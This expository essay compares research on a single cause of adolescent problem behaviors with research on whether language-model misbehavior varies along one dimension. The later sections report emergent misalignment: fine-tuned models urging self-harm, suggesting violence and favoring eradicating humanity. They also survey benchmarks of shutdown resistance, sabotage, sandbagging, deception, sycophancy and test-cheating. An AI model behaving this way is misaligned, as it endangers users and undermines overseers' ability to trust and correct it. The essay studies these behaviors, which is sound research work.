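If a single disposition lies between the causes and the behaviors, any gene or experience that changes the disposition must affect the behaviors in the same proportions. For example, if a genetic difference raises conduct symptoms twice as much as novelty seeking, so should a relevant experience. Young and colleagues compared a model with this restriction to a looser one in which genes and experiences could affect the measures in different patterns. The restricted model fit about as well (a chi-square difference of 1.5 with 3 degrees of freedom). This comparison is a better test of a single variable than ordinary factor analysis, but here it was weak. Experiences that twins don't share contributed so little to the overlap that removing them from the looser model did not significantly worsen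 its fit, so there was hardly any pattern of experience to compare with the genetic pattern. The restricted model also fit only because it gave conduct symptoms and substance experimentation a separate link through the shared environment, which a strict single-cause account would not need.

Genetic studies make it harder to attribute the behaviors to a single cause. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. *A polygenic score for age‐at‐first‐birth predicts disinhibition* (2020) used variants associated with how early people have their first child, in a cohort of 1,999 young people. Those with lower scores had poorer self-control as children and more behavior problems as adolescents. They were also 16 percent more likely to have a criminal record and 14 percent more likely to have been dependent on a substance, and they reported more sexual partners. The same set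 of variants is thus associated with several problem behaviors, as a common inherited liability would require. But the score explained only about half of one percent of the variance in self-control, and the variants it combines may work in quite different ways. As Thomson argued about intelligence tests, correlations can arise from many overlapping influences without a single common cause.

Genes can also work through circumstances. A restless girl may choose bolder friends, who may introduce her to drugs and shoplifting. If her identical twin is just as restless and chooses similar friends, a twin study will count the resulting behavior as genetic, although keeping the girls away from those friends might have prevented it. Twin models also assume that identical and fraternal twins share their environments equally. If identical twins have more friends in common, the models overestimate the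 genetic share. Twin studies don't remove the effect of how people answer questions either, because a readiness to admit misconduct may run in families as well.

The twin results do little to decide between an inherited disposition and the unconventionality Jessor proposed, because religious belief and choice of friends could also be partly heritable. The strongest reason to prefer disinhibition in Young's data is the prominence of ADHD symptoms, since unconventional values would not obviously make a child inattentive. Even this is not decisive, because a child who can't concentrate may do badly at school and come to value it less.

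High heritability also does not mean that a program can't help. Short sight is highly heritable, and glasses correct it.

### Programs that try to change several behaviors

The University of Bristol's summary of *Individual-, Family- and School-level Interventions for Preventing Multiple Risk Behaviours* lists both biological and environmental factors as possible shared causes. It also includes Jessor's idea that one program can reduce several behaviors.

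MacArthur, Caldwell and colleagues (2018), in *Individual-, family-, and school-level interventions targeting multiple risk behaviours in young people*, reviewed 70 randomized trials for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The programs tried to prevent an average of four behaviors each. Programs for individuals or families showed little or no effect on most outcomes within a year, though there were few trials of each kind. School programs open to all students did better.

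*Individual-, family- and school-based interventions to prevent multiple risk behaviours* (Tinner, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) later reviewed 66 trials of programs that addressed two or more substances but no other kind of risk behavior. The table compares the effects of school programs open to all students, measured up to about a year afterward. An odds ratio below 1 means less of the behavior in the program group. For example, if 30 percent of the comparison students drank, an odds ratio of .72 would mean that about 24 percent of the program students did. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

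| Behavior | Programs on several kinds of risk behavior (MacArthur and colleagues) | Programs on substance use only (Tinner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use | .72 (.56–.92) | .94 (.84–1.04) |
| Tobacco use | .77 (.60–.97) | .98 (.83–1.15) |
| Cannabis use | .79 (.62–1.01) | 1.06 (.86–1.31) |
| Illicit drug use | .74 (.55–1.00) | 1.09 (.85–1.39) |
| Antisocial behavior | .81 (.66–.98) | Not covered |
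| Sexual risk behavior | .83 (.61–1.12) | Not covered |
| Unhealthy diet | .82 (.64–1.06) | Not covered |

MacArthur and colleagues concluded that school programs may prevent tobacco, alcohol and illicit drug use and antisocial behavior, and may increase physical activity (odds ratio 1.32), but do not prevent the other behaviors. This difference is not good evidence against a single cause, because the seven estimates for problem behaviors all lie between .72 and .83. Cannabis use and sexual behavior were grouped with the behaviors not prevented mainly because their confidence intervals extend past 1.

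The results can be checked against Jessor's theory. If a program works only by lowering the common factor, its effect on each behavior, measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio, should be roughly proportional to that behavior's loading on the factor. In the 1985 Colorado data, the loadings averaged across the two sexes were about .80 for drunkenness, .65 for marijuana, .61 for deviance and .53 for intercourse. Given the observed odds ratio of .72 for alcohol, the theory predicts odds ratios of about .77 for cannabis, .78 for antisocial behavior and .80 for sexual behavior. The observed values were close, at .79, .81 and .83, but the confidence intervals are so wide that equal effects on every behavior would fit about as well.

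Equal effects would also be expected if the behaviors had no common cause and the program taught students separately about alcohol, cigarettes, fighting and sex. The result for diet fits this explanation better than Jessor's, because he found health habits only modestly related to one another, yet diet improved about as much as antisocial behavior. Students also usually knew they had taken part in a program, and those who had learned which answers adults wanted could give them on every question. MacArthur and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate at best for these outcomes and very low for antisocial behavior.

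Programs that did not directly target the later behaviors are more informative. The Fast Track program in the United States tried to reduce early aggressive and disruptive behavior in high-risk children. Ten years after it ended, participants drank less and showed less antisocial behavior than the comparison group, and their odds of sexual risk behavior were 38% lower (among 650 people). A common cause would explain these later effects, but so would a sequence in which less aggressive children made different friends, who then influenced their other behavior.

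Other trials were less consistent. Positive Action, a character program for elementary schools in Hawaii, reduced smoking and greatly reduced sexual activity (odds ratio .18). The Gatehouse Project, an Australian program to improve the social climate of schools, reduced smoking but had no clear effect on sexual risk behavior. Seven trials in the review reported that some risk behavior had increased among participants.

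For all four kinds of substance use, the broader programs had larger estimated effects than programs that addressed only substance use. This mildly supports a shared cause, since a program that reaches beyond drugs is more likely to affect whatever causes drug use. However, each difference is only borderline statistically significant. The two sets of trials also differ in other ways, and none of the trials randomly assigned schools to one kind of program or the other.

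### When a program does not reach the cause

A school program can show whether unconventionality or impulsiveness causes problem behaviors only if it changes that trait. If the trait stays the same, little or no change in the behaviors doesn't show that the trait isn't a cause. Similarly, a trial of a drug that fails to lower blood pressure can't show whether high blood pressure causes strokes.

Many of the programs had little chance of changing such things. The most common program length in Tinner's review was less than three months. According to *Community mobilisation approaches to preventing adolescent multiple risk behaviour* (2024), most programs address nearby causes such as peers or family rather than the wider social conditions in which teenagers live. If the shared cause is a neighborhood with nothing to do after school, classroom lessons won't change it.

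Uneven effects are no more conclusive, because a program can act on a common cause and on single behaviors at the same time. A program might strengthen students' attachment to school, which would reduce all the problem behaviors a little, and also teach students to refuse cigarettes, which would reduce smoking further. Smoking would then fall most, even though the behaviors shared a cause and the program had acted on it.

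If supporters of a common cause can say after every disappointing trial that the program failed to change that cause, no trial could count against them. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the supposed cause before and after the program. Neither review pooled any measure of conventional values or of friends' behavior, so their averages cannot show whether the programs changed either.

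A trial that measured unconventionality could provide evidence against the theory. Suppose a program lowered it by a quarter of a standard deviation, and drinking has a loading of .8 on unconventionality and early sex .5. Drinking should then fall by .20 of a standard deviation and early sex by about .13. Detecting the smaller effect reliably would take about 1,000 students in each group, and more if the researchers assigned whole schools. If unconventionality fell but the behaviors did not change, unconventionality could not be their main cause.

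## Whether the pattern holds across ages, groups and decades

Jessor defined problem behavior by what conventional society disapproves of, which varies with a person's age. Osgood and colleagues therefore proposed that a behavior belongs to the general tendency toward deviance only at ages when it is deviant. If they are right, the behaviors that make up the syndrome change as people grow up, and they may also differ between countries and decades.

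The proposition also helps separate two of the suggested causes. If the common cause is unconventionality, drinking should gradually stop being part of the syndrome once a person is old enough to drink legally, because it is no longer an act of defiance. If the cause is poor impulse control, legality should matter much less, since an impulsive person will probably drink too much at 25 as well as at 16.

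### Drinking before and after it is legal

In the data of Osgood and colleagues, heavy drinking became less closely related to the general tendency as respondents reached the legal drinking age, while use of illicit drugs other than marijuana became more closely related to it. If the general tendency had simply weakened with age, both relationships would have weakened.

The adult Colorado data look similar. Use of illicit drugs other than marijuana usually had the highest loading, and drunkenness had almost no loading in one group of women.

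But the difference may come from access to alcohol rather than disapproval. A seventeen-year-old who wants to get drunk has to find an older friend or a careless shop, while a twenty-two-year-old can just buy the alcohol. Easy access lets conventional people drink heavily too, which would weaken the link even if attitudes to drinking hadn't changed.

Hale and Viner (2016), in *The correlates and course of multiple health risk behaviour in adolescence*, followed a much larger group past the legal drinking age. Their national panel in England had 15,588 participants at age 14, of whom 12,416 remained at 16 and 9,548 at 19. The table gives the odds ratio for each pair of behaviors. At 14, for example, the odds of having tried cannabis were about 22 times as high for regular smokers as for other participants.

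| Pair of behaviors | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cannabis | 22.2 | 13.0 | – |
| Smoking and delinquency | 11.0 | 6.1 | – |
| Cannabis and delinquency | 7.4 | 6.4 | – |
| Drinking and cannabis (any drug at 19) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Smoking and drinking | 6.0 | 5.3 | – |
| Drinking and delinquency | 4.7 | 5.2 | – |
| Drug use and unsafe sex | – | – | 2.7 |
| Drinking and unsafe sex | – | – | 1.9 |

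Hale and Viner concluded that the links weaken through adolescence. Between 14 and 16, that conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Odds ratios tend to be larger when behaviors are rare, and in those two years the share of regular smokers rose from about 6 to 17 percent and the share who had tried cannabis from about 10 to 28 percent. If people engage in a behavior once a normally distributed underlying tendency passes some threshold, the published percentages imply how strongly the tendencies correlate. For smoking and cannabis, the correlation is almost unchanged, at about .73 at 14 and .71 at 16. For smoking and delinquency it falls from about .60 to .53, and for drinking and cannabis it rises from about .54 to .61. On this measure, there is little sign that the links weaken before 16.

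The drop after 16 is larger. The same calculation for drinking and drug use gives about .39 at 19. But the questions had changed by then, from weekly drinking to drinking at least three or four times a week, and from ever having tried cannabis to using any drug in the past four weeks. Hale and Viner warn that the figures at 19 are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The 19-year-olds' earlier lives are better evidence that drinking had become less closely linked to the other behaviors. The odds ratios below compare participants who had each characteristic with those who did not.

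| Earlier characteristic | Unsafe sex at 19 | Heavy drinking at 19 | Drug use at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoked regularly at both 14 and 16 | 3.25 | 1.06 | 5.28 |
| Delinquent at both 14 and 16 | 4.33 | 1.65 | 5.32 |
| Drank regularly at both 14 and 16 | 3.00 | 3.82 | 3.96 |
| Low school attainment at 14 | 1.71 | .62 | .95 |
| Most deprived fifth of areas, against the least | 2.26 | .43 | .98 |

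Heavy drinkers at 19 tended to come from better-off areas and to have done well at school. Young people who had smoked throughout their mid-teens were no more likely than others to drink heavily at 19. Drinking at 19 was thus only weakly linked to earlier trouble, while drinking in the mid-teens predicted later drug use and unsafe sex quite strongly, as the age-norm proposition would lead one to expect. The measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it counts how often people drank, not how much, so someone who has a glass of wine with dinner four times a week counts as a heavy drinker.

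### Sexes, ethnic groups and countries

A syndrome that works the same way in everyone should have the same factor loadings in every group, a property statisticians call measurement invariance. *Gender and grade-level comparisons in the structure of problem behaviors among adolescents* (2010) tested this on 6,504 American adolescents from a national survey, using a second-order factor above academic failure, aggression, substance use and risky sexual activity. The structure was only partly the same for boys and girls and for lower and higher grades, and the differences were in aggression. Students in higher grades had more academic failure, substance use and risky sex than those in lower grades, but the paper did not report that they had more aggression. This fits the age-norm idea reasonably well, though boys and girls may also differ in what they count as a fight.

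A dissertation, *The relationship between risk factors and problem behaviors in adolescence*, used the same survey and also found support for a general problem-behavior factor, which covered school failure, violence, substance use and casual sex. Because the sample was the same, this is not independent confirmation.

Groups can also differ in how much of each behavior they report, and a single general tendency explains these differences badly. Grucza, Krueger and colleagues (2017), in *Declines in prevalence of adolescent substance use disorders and delinquent behaviors*, analyzed a household survey of 210,599 Americans aged 12 to 17. They counted how many of six delinquent behaviors and six substance use disorders each person had in the past year. (A substance use disorder means use that causes serious problems or dependence.) The averages per 100 adolescents were:

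| Group | Delinquent behaviors | Substance use disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 63.0 | 13.1 |
| Girls | 41.7 | 13.9 |
| White | 47.5 | 15.7 |
| Black | 70.5 | 7.7 |
| Aged 12–13 | 48.0 | 2.7 |
| Aged 16–17 | 54.0 | 25.2 |

Black adolescents reported about 50% more delinquent behaviors than white adolescents but half as many substance use disorders. Delinquency hardly rose with age, while substance use disorders became nine times as common. If the groups differed only in their general tendency toward problem behavior, a group higher on one measure would be higher on the other. Something specific to drugs or to delinquency must therefore differ between the groups, such as access, local custom or neighborhood safety. The table does not show whether the correlation between the behaviors differs from group to group. In every group, teenagers with a drug problem could still be more likely than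 others to steal.

The broadest international test comes from Vazsonyi, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Jessor's problem behavior theory*, with 10,310 adolescents in Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Spain, Switzerland, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. They found that a problem-behavior syndrome was linked in very similar ways across the eight countries to two kinds of protection (rules and support) and three kinds of risk (other people's example, opportunity and personal vulnerability). But they measured the syndrome by vandalism, general deviance, school misconduct, theft and assault. Adults everywhere object to theft and assault, so these measures could not show whether the syndrome's contents depend on local disapproval. Teenage drinking would have been a harder test, because countries differ much more about it.

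Vazsonyi, Chen and colleagues (2008) did include alcohol in an earlier comparison, *A test of Jessor's problem behavior theory*, which covered 9,043 adolescents in Georgia and 8,348 in Switzerland. Their five measures were alcohol use, drug use, problems resulting from each, and deviance. The syndrome appeared in both countries, although the Swiss participants were nearly 18 on average and the Georgians between 15 and 16. But four of the five measures concerned alcohol or drugs, so the result has the same weakness as Donovan and Jessor's Study II. It also adds little to the Georgian result of Javakhishvili and colleagues, because the two Georgian samples differ by only one person before exclusions and so almost certainly come from the same survey.

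The risk and protective factors in that study explained only 13 percent of the variance in Georgia and 10 percent in Switzerland, far less than the theory's variables explained in Ireland and Colorado. The predictors included stress, depression and attachment to family, but not friends' drinking or drug use, the kind of measure that predicted best in Colorado. The syndrome can therefore appear in a country where the theory explains little of it.

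Jessor's group also compared 1,368 Chinese students with 1,087 American ones in grades 9 to 11. Among the protective factors, rules and sanctions mattered most for problem behavior. This fits problem behavior theory, which defines such behavior by social disapproval.

### Early sex

Early intercourse is the least consistent part of the syndrome. In Colorado, it grouped with the other behaviors among high-school students in 1985 but not among college men in 1973. Among the English 19-year-olds, the weakest link was between unsafe sex and heavy drinking. The college men and the 19-year-olds were old enough for intercourse to be ordinary, so the age-norm proposition would explain both results, except that unsafe sex is still a risk at 19 and was still associated with drug use.

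Age is not the whole explanation, because one of Blatt-Eisengart's classes consisted of adolescents who were high only in risky sex. Neither of the two international comparisons by Vazsonyi and colleagues measured sexual behavior, so they don't show whether early sex is part of the syndrome in countries that view it differently.

### What falling rates can show

American teenagers have become less likely to drink, smoke, fight, steal and have sex early. These behaviors could have declined together because a single underlying tendency weakened, or because separate causes acted in the same years. Grucza and colleagues mention that states adopted laws against bullying in roughly the same period that states and many cities made it harder for minors to buy alcohol and tobacco.

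Grucza and colleagues found that from 2003 to 2014 the average number of delinquent behaviors fell by 34 percent and the average number of substance use disorders by 49 percent. To test for more than parallel declines, they fitted a model in which each behavior depends on a person's level of one underlying trait. That dependence stayed approximately the same from year to year, while the average level of the trait fell by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

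Two behaviors might each involve 10 percent of teenagers but have different loadings on the trait, .8 for one and .5 for the other. If the trait's average falls by .35 standard deviations and nothing else changes, the first behavior drops to about 5.9 percent and the second to about 7.3 percent. A decline in the trait alone would therefore reduce every behavior with a substantial loading, but by different amounts.

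The prevalence of handgun carrying rose by 0.3 percent a year, which is indistinguishable from no change, while the other five delinquent behaviors each fell by 3 to 5 percent a year. Grucza and colleagues suggest that carrying a handgun alongside other delinquency became less common, while carrying one without other delinquency became more common.

Their preferred model could overlook such an exception because they compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, which in a sample this large penalizes each extra parameter by about 12 points. The model that let everything change from year to year had 242 more parameters than the stable one. Before the penalty, it fit better by about 1,450 points, compared with about 242 expected by chance, but the penalty was larger than this improvement. The stable model is still a good approximation, since the difference per person is tiny, but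 the comparison supports at most "approximately one trend." Delinquency and substance use disorders also correlated at .74 as separate factors, so two related tendencies that declined together would describe the data about as well.

*A Decline in Propensity Toward Risk Behaviors Among U.S. Adolescents* (2019) covers a longer period, 1999 to 2017, and includes sexual activity. It uses 147,800 responses to a school survey. One factor explained 53 to 62 percent of the variance, depending on sex and grade, and its average fell by .54 to .73 standard deviations. Every behavior except weapon carrying declined, and the factor's structure mostly held, with exceptions involving cigarettes and cannabis.

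Cannabis use is the clearest case of a behavior that stopped following the same trend as the others. Among American 12th-graders, according to *Reframing Substance Misuse Prevention*, the share who had drunk alcohol in the past month fell from 51.3 percent in 1992 to 29.3 percent in 2019, while the share who had used marijuana rose from 11.9 to 22.3 percent. If a single tendency increases both behaviors, a change in that tendency can't explain why one fell and the other rose. Cigarette smoking fell too, but part of its decline in the 2010s may reflect teenagers who switched to vaping without becoming any more conventional.

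More recent figures are consistent with a broad decline but add little about its structure. HomeWord's *Adolescents Engaged in Fewer External Risky Behaviors* (2025) describes research in which substance use and violence among American students continued to fall up to 2021. Over the same period, a small but growing share of adolescents had elevated symptoms of depression, which fits the division between conduct and mood. *Trends in substance use and associations with internet use* reports that past-year drinking among high-school students in Japan fell from 14.7 percent in 2018 to 8.0 percent in 2024. Illicit drug use never exceeded 0.3 percent, so it could not have fallen much.

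### Why averages and correlations can part

A behavior that breaks away counts against an unchanging syndrome, but it does not show that the behavior has stopped belonging to the syndrome. Person i's score on behavior j in a given year can be written as

score(i, j) = m(j) + λ(j) × G(i) + remainder

where m(j) is the level of behavior j that everyone shares that year, and λ(j) and G(i) are the loading and the person's general tendency, as before. Correlations between behaviors do not depend on m(j), so cannabis could become cheaper for everyone while its users remained the students most likely to steal. By the same reasoning, all the behaviors could fall together for separate reasons in a population where they had never correlated at all.

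If the age-norm proposition is right, the loading for cannabis on the general factor should also fall as adults come to accept the drug, and the loading for smoking should rise as they turn against cigarettes. Averages can't test this, because it requires the loadings for each year and a measure of how much people disapprove of each drug, not only changes in its use.

The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Grucza and colleagues suggest reduced exposure to lead in childhood, wider use of stimulant medication, and less child abuse, all of which could change a young person's disposition. Borodovsky, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *U.S. Trends in Adolescent Substance Use and Conduct Problems*, looked at circumstances instead. Among 44,842 12th-graders from 1999 to 2017, unsupervised in-person socializing fell by about 30 percent, as did risk behaviors. The fall in socializing statistically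 accounted for about 86 percent of the fall in risk behaviors.

Unchaperoned socializing appears here again, this time as an explanation for change. The 86 percent figure depends on more than two trends falling together, because the method also requires students who socialize more to take more risks than others in the same year. But it doesn't show which came first. A generation that had become more cautious for some other reason would also go out less and drink less, and the statistics would look the same. Borodovsky and colleagues themselves say it is unknown whether the effect is causal.

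## Whether misbehavior in language models varies along one dimension

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it to answer people helpfully. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. One would expect it to change mainly how the model handles that kind of request.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code changed its behavior far beyond coding. *Nature* published their work in January 2026. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), the model answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and arguing for eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term emergent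 misalignment for broad misbehavior that appears in a model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

A common explanation is that the model takes on a persona, a character with consistent traits. The text that models learn from contains many characters, and a malicious one is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code. Fine-tuning on such code could therefore strengthen the malicious character and make its other behaviors more likely too. The persona would then be a shared cause of different kinds of misbehavior, as unconventionality is for teenagers in Jessor's theory.

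Researchers have used three methods to look for a single dimension of misbehavior, and finding it with one does not mean the others will find it too. Some compare finished models, as a survey compares teenagers. Others fine-tune models and record which behaviors change together. Still others search a network's internal activity for something that produces several misbehaviors at once.

### Differences between models

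*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is the closest counterpart to Donovan and Jessor's 1985 analysis. Petrova and Burden tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as flattering users, resisting shutdown and sabotaging a long task. Good behavior usually had a downside in these scenarios, such as disappointing the user by being honest. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 24 models, was also the judge, scoring responses from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

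Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others. The average correlation between behaviors was .54, and 95.3 percent of the correlations were positive. The first principal component, the weighted total of the 37 scores that captures the most variance, explained 60.2 percent of it. The second component explained 7.8 percent, no more than random data of the same size would produce. Petrova and Burden compare the result to the general factor in human intelligence tests, so Thomson's objection to that factor applies here too.

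They also report a Cronbach's alpha of .978, a measure of how closely a set of items vary together. This adds little evidence for a single dimension, because alpha rises with the number of items. Two unrelated groups of 18 behaviors, with correlations of .6 within each group, would together have an alpha of about .94.

The sample is a more serious problem. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they had fewer models than behaviors, so the structure may not be stable. They also point out that developers may apply similar training to all of these objectives. A company that trains its models against deception probably trains them against manipulation and sabotage too, and the scores would then rise together even if the behaviors had nothing in common inside the model. The 24 models also come from only nine companies, so they are not fully independent of one another.

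Capability could also be the common cause. Across the 19 models with a general capability score, it correlated .72 with the alignment component. If capability is related to the behaviors only through that component, it accounts for more than half of the average correlation of .54 (.72² × .602 ≈ .31). Perhaps more capable models are better at identifying what a situation requires. Or the richest companies may spend more on both capability and alignment, in which case neither causes the other.

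One behavior, self-preservation, had a negative loading (−.113). Petrova and Burden suggest that it is in tension with general alignment, and describe models with high general scores as less self-preserving. But a score of 5 on their scale means that a model handled the scenario well, so a negative loading should mean that the better models did slightly worse at avoiding self-preservation. The loading is too small to support either reading, since it corresponds to about 1 percent of the variance, and with 24 models a correlation has to exceed about .40 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The safest conclusion is that self-preservation was unrelated to the other behaviors. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) also had a low loading, .232, but nearly every model scored close to 5 on it, which leaves little variation for any factor to explain.

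The judge could also have made the behaviors look more alike than they are. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters (a correlation of .84), but the judge and the raters seldom marked the same specific faults in a response (an overlap of .11 on a scale from 0 to 1). If a model's general manner affected the judge's scores, it would raise every correlation between behaviors, much as a willingness to admit misconduct does in a questionnaire.

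*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a larger and later analysis, found that misbehavior did not vary along one dimension. It used eight existing safety benchmarks and had complete data for 134 models. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fit very badly (an RMSEA of .32), while three factors explained 77 percent and fit well.

They called one factor refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on three of the benchmarks also refused more harmless requests that sounded harmful, and these refusals count as errors on another benchmark. Scores on that benchmark correlated between −.67 and −.77 with two of the refusal tests. A single factor could account for this with a negative loading, but not for truthfulness, the second factor, which correlated .01 with refusal strictness. Contextual harm, the third factor, correlated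 .65 with refusal strictness.

Some of this structure may come from how the benchmarks were scored. Language models scored only the four benchmarks in the refusal factor, and only the two in the contextual-harm factor were scored by searching the answers for set phrases. The truthfulness factor also depends on just two benchmarks, one of which tests refusal of harmful requests. So the evidence for exactly three factors is weak. But shared scoring cannot explain why strict models did badly on the harmless requests, because it would push those correlations up.

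*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests and found even less in common between the tests. The average rank correlation was .107, which is small but clearly above zero.

| Analysis | Models | Measures | Share of variance on the first dimension |
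|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 from nine companies | 37 behaviors | 60% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 from many developers | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | OpenAI models, o3 to GPT-5.5 | A large set of public and internal alignment tests | 28% (15 to 21% expected by chance) |

The three figures conflict less than they appear to. Models from a single company share most of their training, and correlations tend to be weaker in such a uniform sample, as they were among the young offenders in Montreal. Petrova and Burden also gave full marks only to answers that were both appropriate and helpful. A model that refused everything would score badly, so strictness could not appear as a separate dimension.

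Asking the models about themselves does not solve this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes five factors in the models' answers to 240 questionnaire items, but it also reports a gap between those answers and human ratings of how the same models responded to ordinary prompts.

### Changes caused by fine-tuning

Different kinds of misbehavior may vary together across finished models because they share a cause or because companies train against all of them at once. Comparing finished models cannot distinguish these explanations, but fine-tuning experiments can, because the researchers choose what to change. If training a model to misbehave in one way also makes it misbehave in the others, the others depend on something that the training altered.

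Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to measure this. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They measured eight behaviors on 3,202 test items: hallucination (making things up), sycophancy, deception, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, abusive content, discrimination, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each fine-tuned model, they left out test items on the subject of its training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not tested on medical items.

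They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose deception rate rises from 70 to 85 percent has a shift of .5. The average shift was .23 for models fine-tuned on bad answers and −.02 for models fine-tuned on good answers, usually to the same prompts. The change was therefore caused by the bad answers rather than by fine-tuning itself.

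The table gives the average shift over the 13 datasets for five of the eight models.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Dangerous content | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | .57 | .73 | .44 | .64 | .64 | .18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .31 | .41 | .13 | .45 | .28 | .08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | .22 | .20 | .12 | .59 | .08 | .04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .08 | .00 | .01 | .43 | .03 | .00 |
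| Qwen3.8-27B | .00 | .00 | .00 | .01 | .00 | .00 |

To see how many dimensions the changes amounted to, Domingues and colleagues calculated an effective dimensionality from the correlations among the eight behaviors. For eight measures, the formula they used reduces to

effective dimensionality = 8 / (1 + 7m)

where m is the average squared correlation between two behaviors. The result is 8 if the behaviors are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. Domingues and colleagues obtained 1.63, compared with 7.38 after they shuffled the behavior labels. A value of 1.63 corresponds to a typical correlation of about .75, which is higher than nearly all the correlations in the adolescent surveys. The first component explained 77.5 percent of the variance, and all eight behaviors had positive loadings on it.

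This is the strongest evidence for one dimension in models, but it is narrower than it seems. The team subtracted each dataset's average before calculating the correlations, so the result leaves out differences between datasets and mostly reflects how strongly each model reacts. Ministral changed on almost everything, while Qwen3.8 didn't change at all. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method, which trains a small add-on to the network, reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. If so, its eight shifts are all zero because the training hardly took hold. Those zeros raise every correlation without being evidence of a shared disposition, just as a few students who skipped every session of a prevention program would make its effects look uniform.

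They also examined the usual measure of emergent misalignment, the share of bad answers to eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. This rate tracked the overall size of the change well (a rank correlation of .84), but it left 40.5 percent of the variance in the behavior profiles unexplained. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates, the largest difference between them on any one behavior was typically .28, compared with .07 when the team measured the same model on different samples of the test items. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions but still shifted by .18 on discrimination.

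These findings are compatible. Even the best single number leaves 22.5 percent of the variance unexplained after each dataset's average is subtracted. A rate based on eight questions is not the best single number, and it also has to account for the differences between datasets, which the other calculation removed.

The rate explained the least variance in deception (28 percent) and sycophancy (43 percent), compared with more than 75 percent for hallucination, anti-human sentiment and abusive content. Deception also dominated the second component, which explained 9.8 percent of the variance, and CBRN dominated the third. Osgood and colleagues would have called a component that belongs almost entirely to one behavior a specific factor. The ordering test from the Swedish class study leads to the same conclusion. Gemma-3-12B changed less than Llama on seven behaviors but more on deception, and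 Gemma-4-31B hardly changed on anything except deception, which rose from about 70 to 83 percent.

Deception and CBRN are also the behaviors that the two judge models scored least reliably. The judges' agreement with a human annotator was .36 and .44 for deception and .30 for CBRN, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with an average of about .6 over all eight behaviors. Each figure rests on only about 22 responses, but scoring errors may explain some of deception's apparent independence from the other behaviors. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so their results can't distinguish a dataset that reliably produces deception from a single run that happened to turn out deceptive.

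Another way to test for one dimension is to reverse the training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct versions of the same material. They measured how harmful each model's answers were, how often it chose the harmful option when asked about its intentions, and how harmful it rated itself. Across 15 models, the correlations among the three measures ranged from .79 to .90, and the researchers conclude that models can report on their own safety.

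Correlations like these come largely from the contrast between untouched models near zero and badly misaligned ones. The averages for the groups in between look different:

| Group | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | .71 | .92 | .62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | .43 | .09 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .19 | .36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | .24 | .05 | .23 |

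These groups fail the ordering test as well. The retrained trivia models gave slightly more harmful answers than the insecure-code models, yet they stated harmful intentions about half as often and rated themselves much less harmful. Retraining had apparently repaired what the models said about themselves more thoroughly than what they did. (The harm measure keeps only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, which probably exaggerates how much harmful behavior was left.)

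Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behavior in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior. Compared with a model given the same amount of training without those conversations, it did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The gains were uneven across tests, with its score rising from .136 to .400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks and from .595 to .663 for not deceiving in its written reasoning. The improvement in general misalignment could have been due to chance.

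This resembles a successful trial of the kind of prevention program Jessor had in mind. But the health conversations, though limited to one subject, rewarded good conduct in general. The result is therefore clearer evidence that good conduct carries over from one subject to another than that one kind of good conduct leads to the others.

### Features and components inside the network

Researchers infer the common factor in adolescents from correlations between behaviors, but in a language model they can look for the factor inside the network, alter it, and see which behaviors change.

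In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car repair, and on insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then turned these up or down and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

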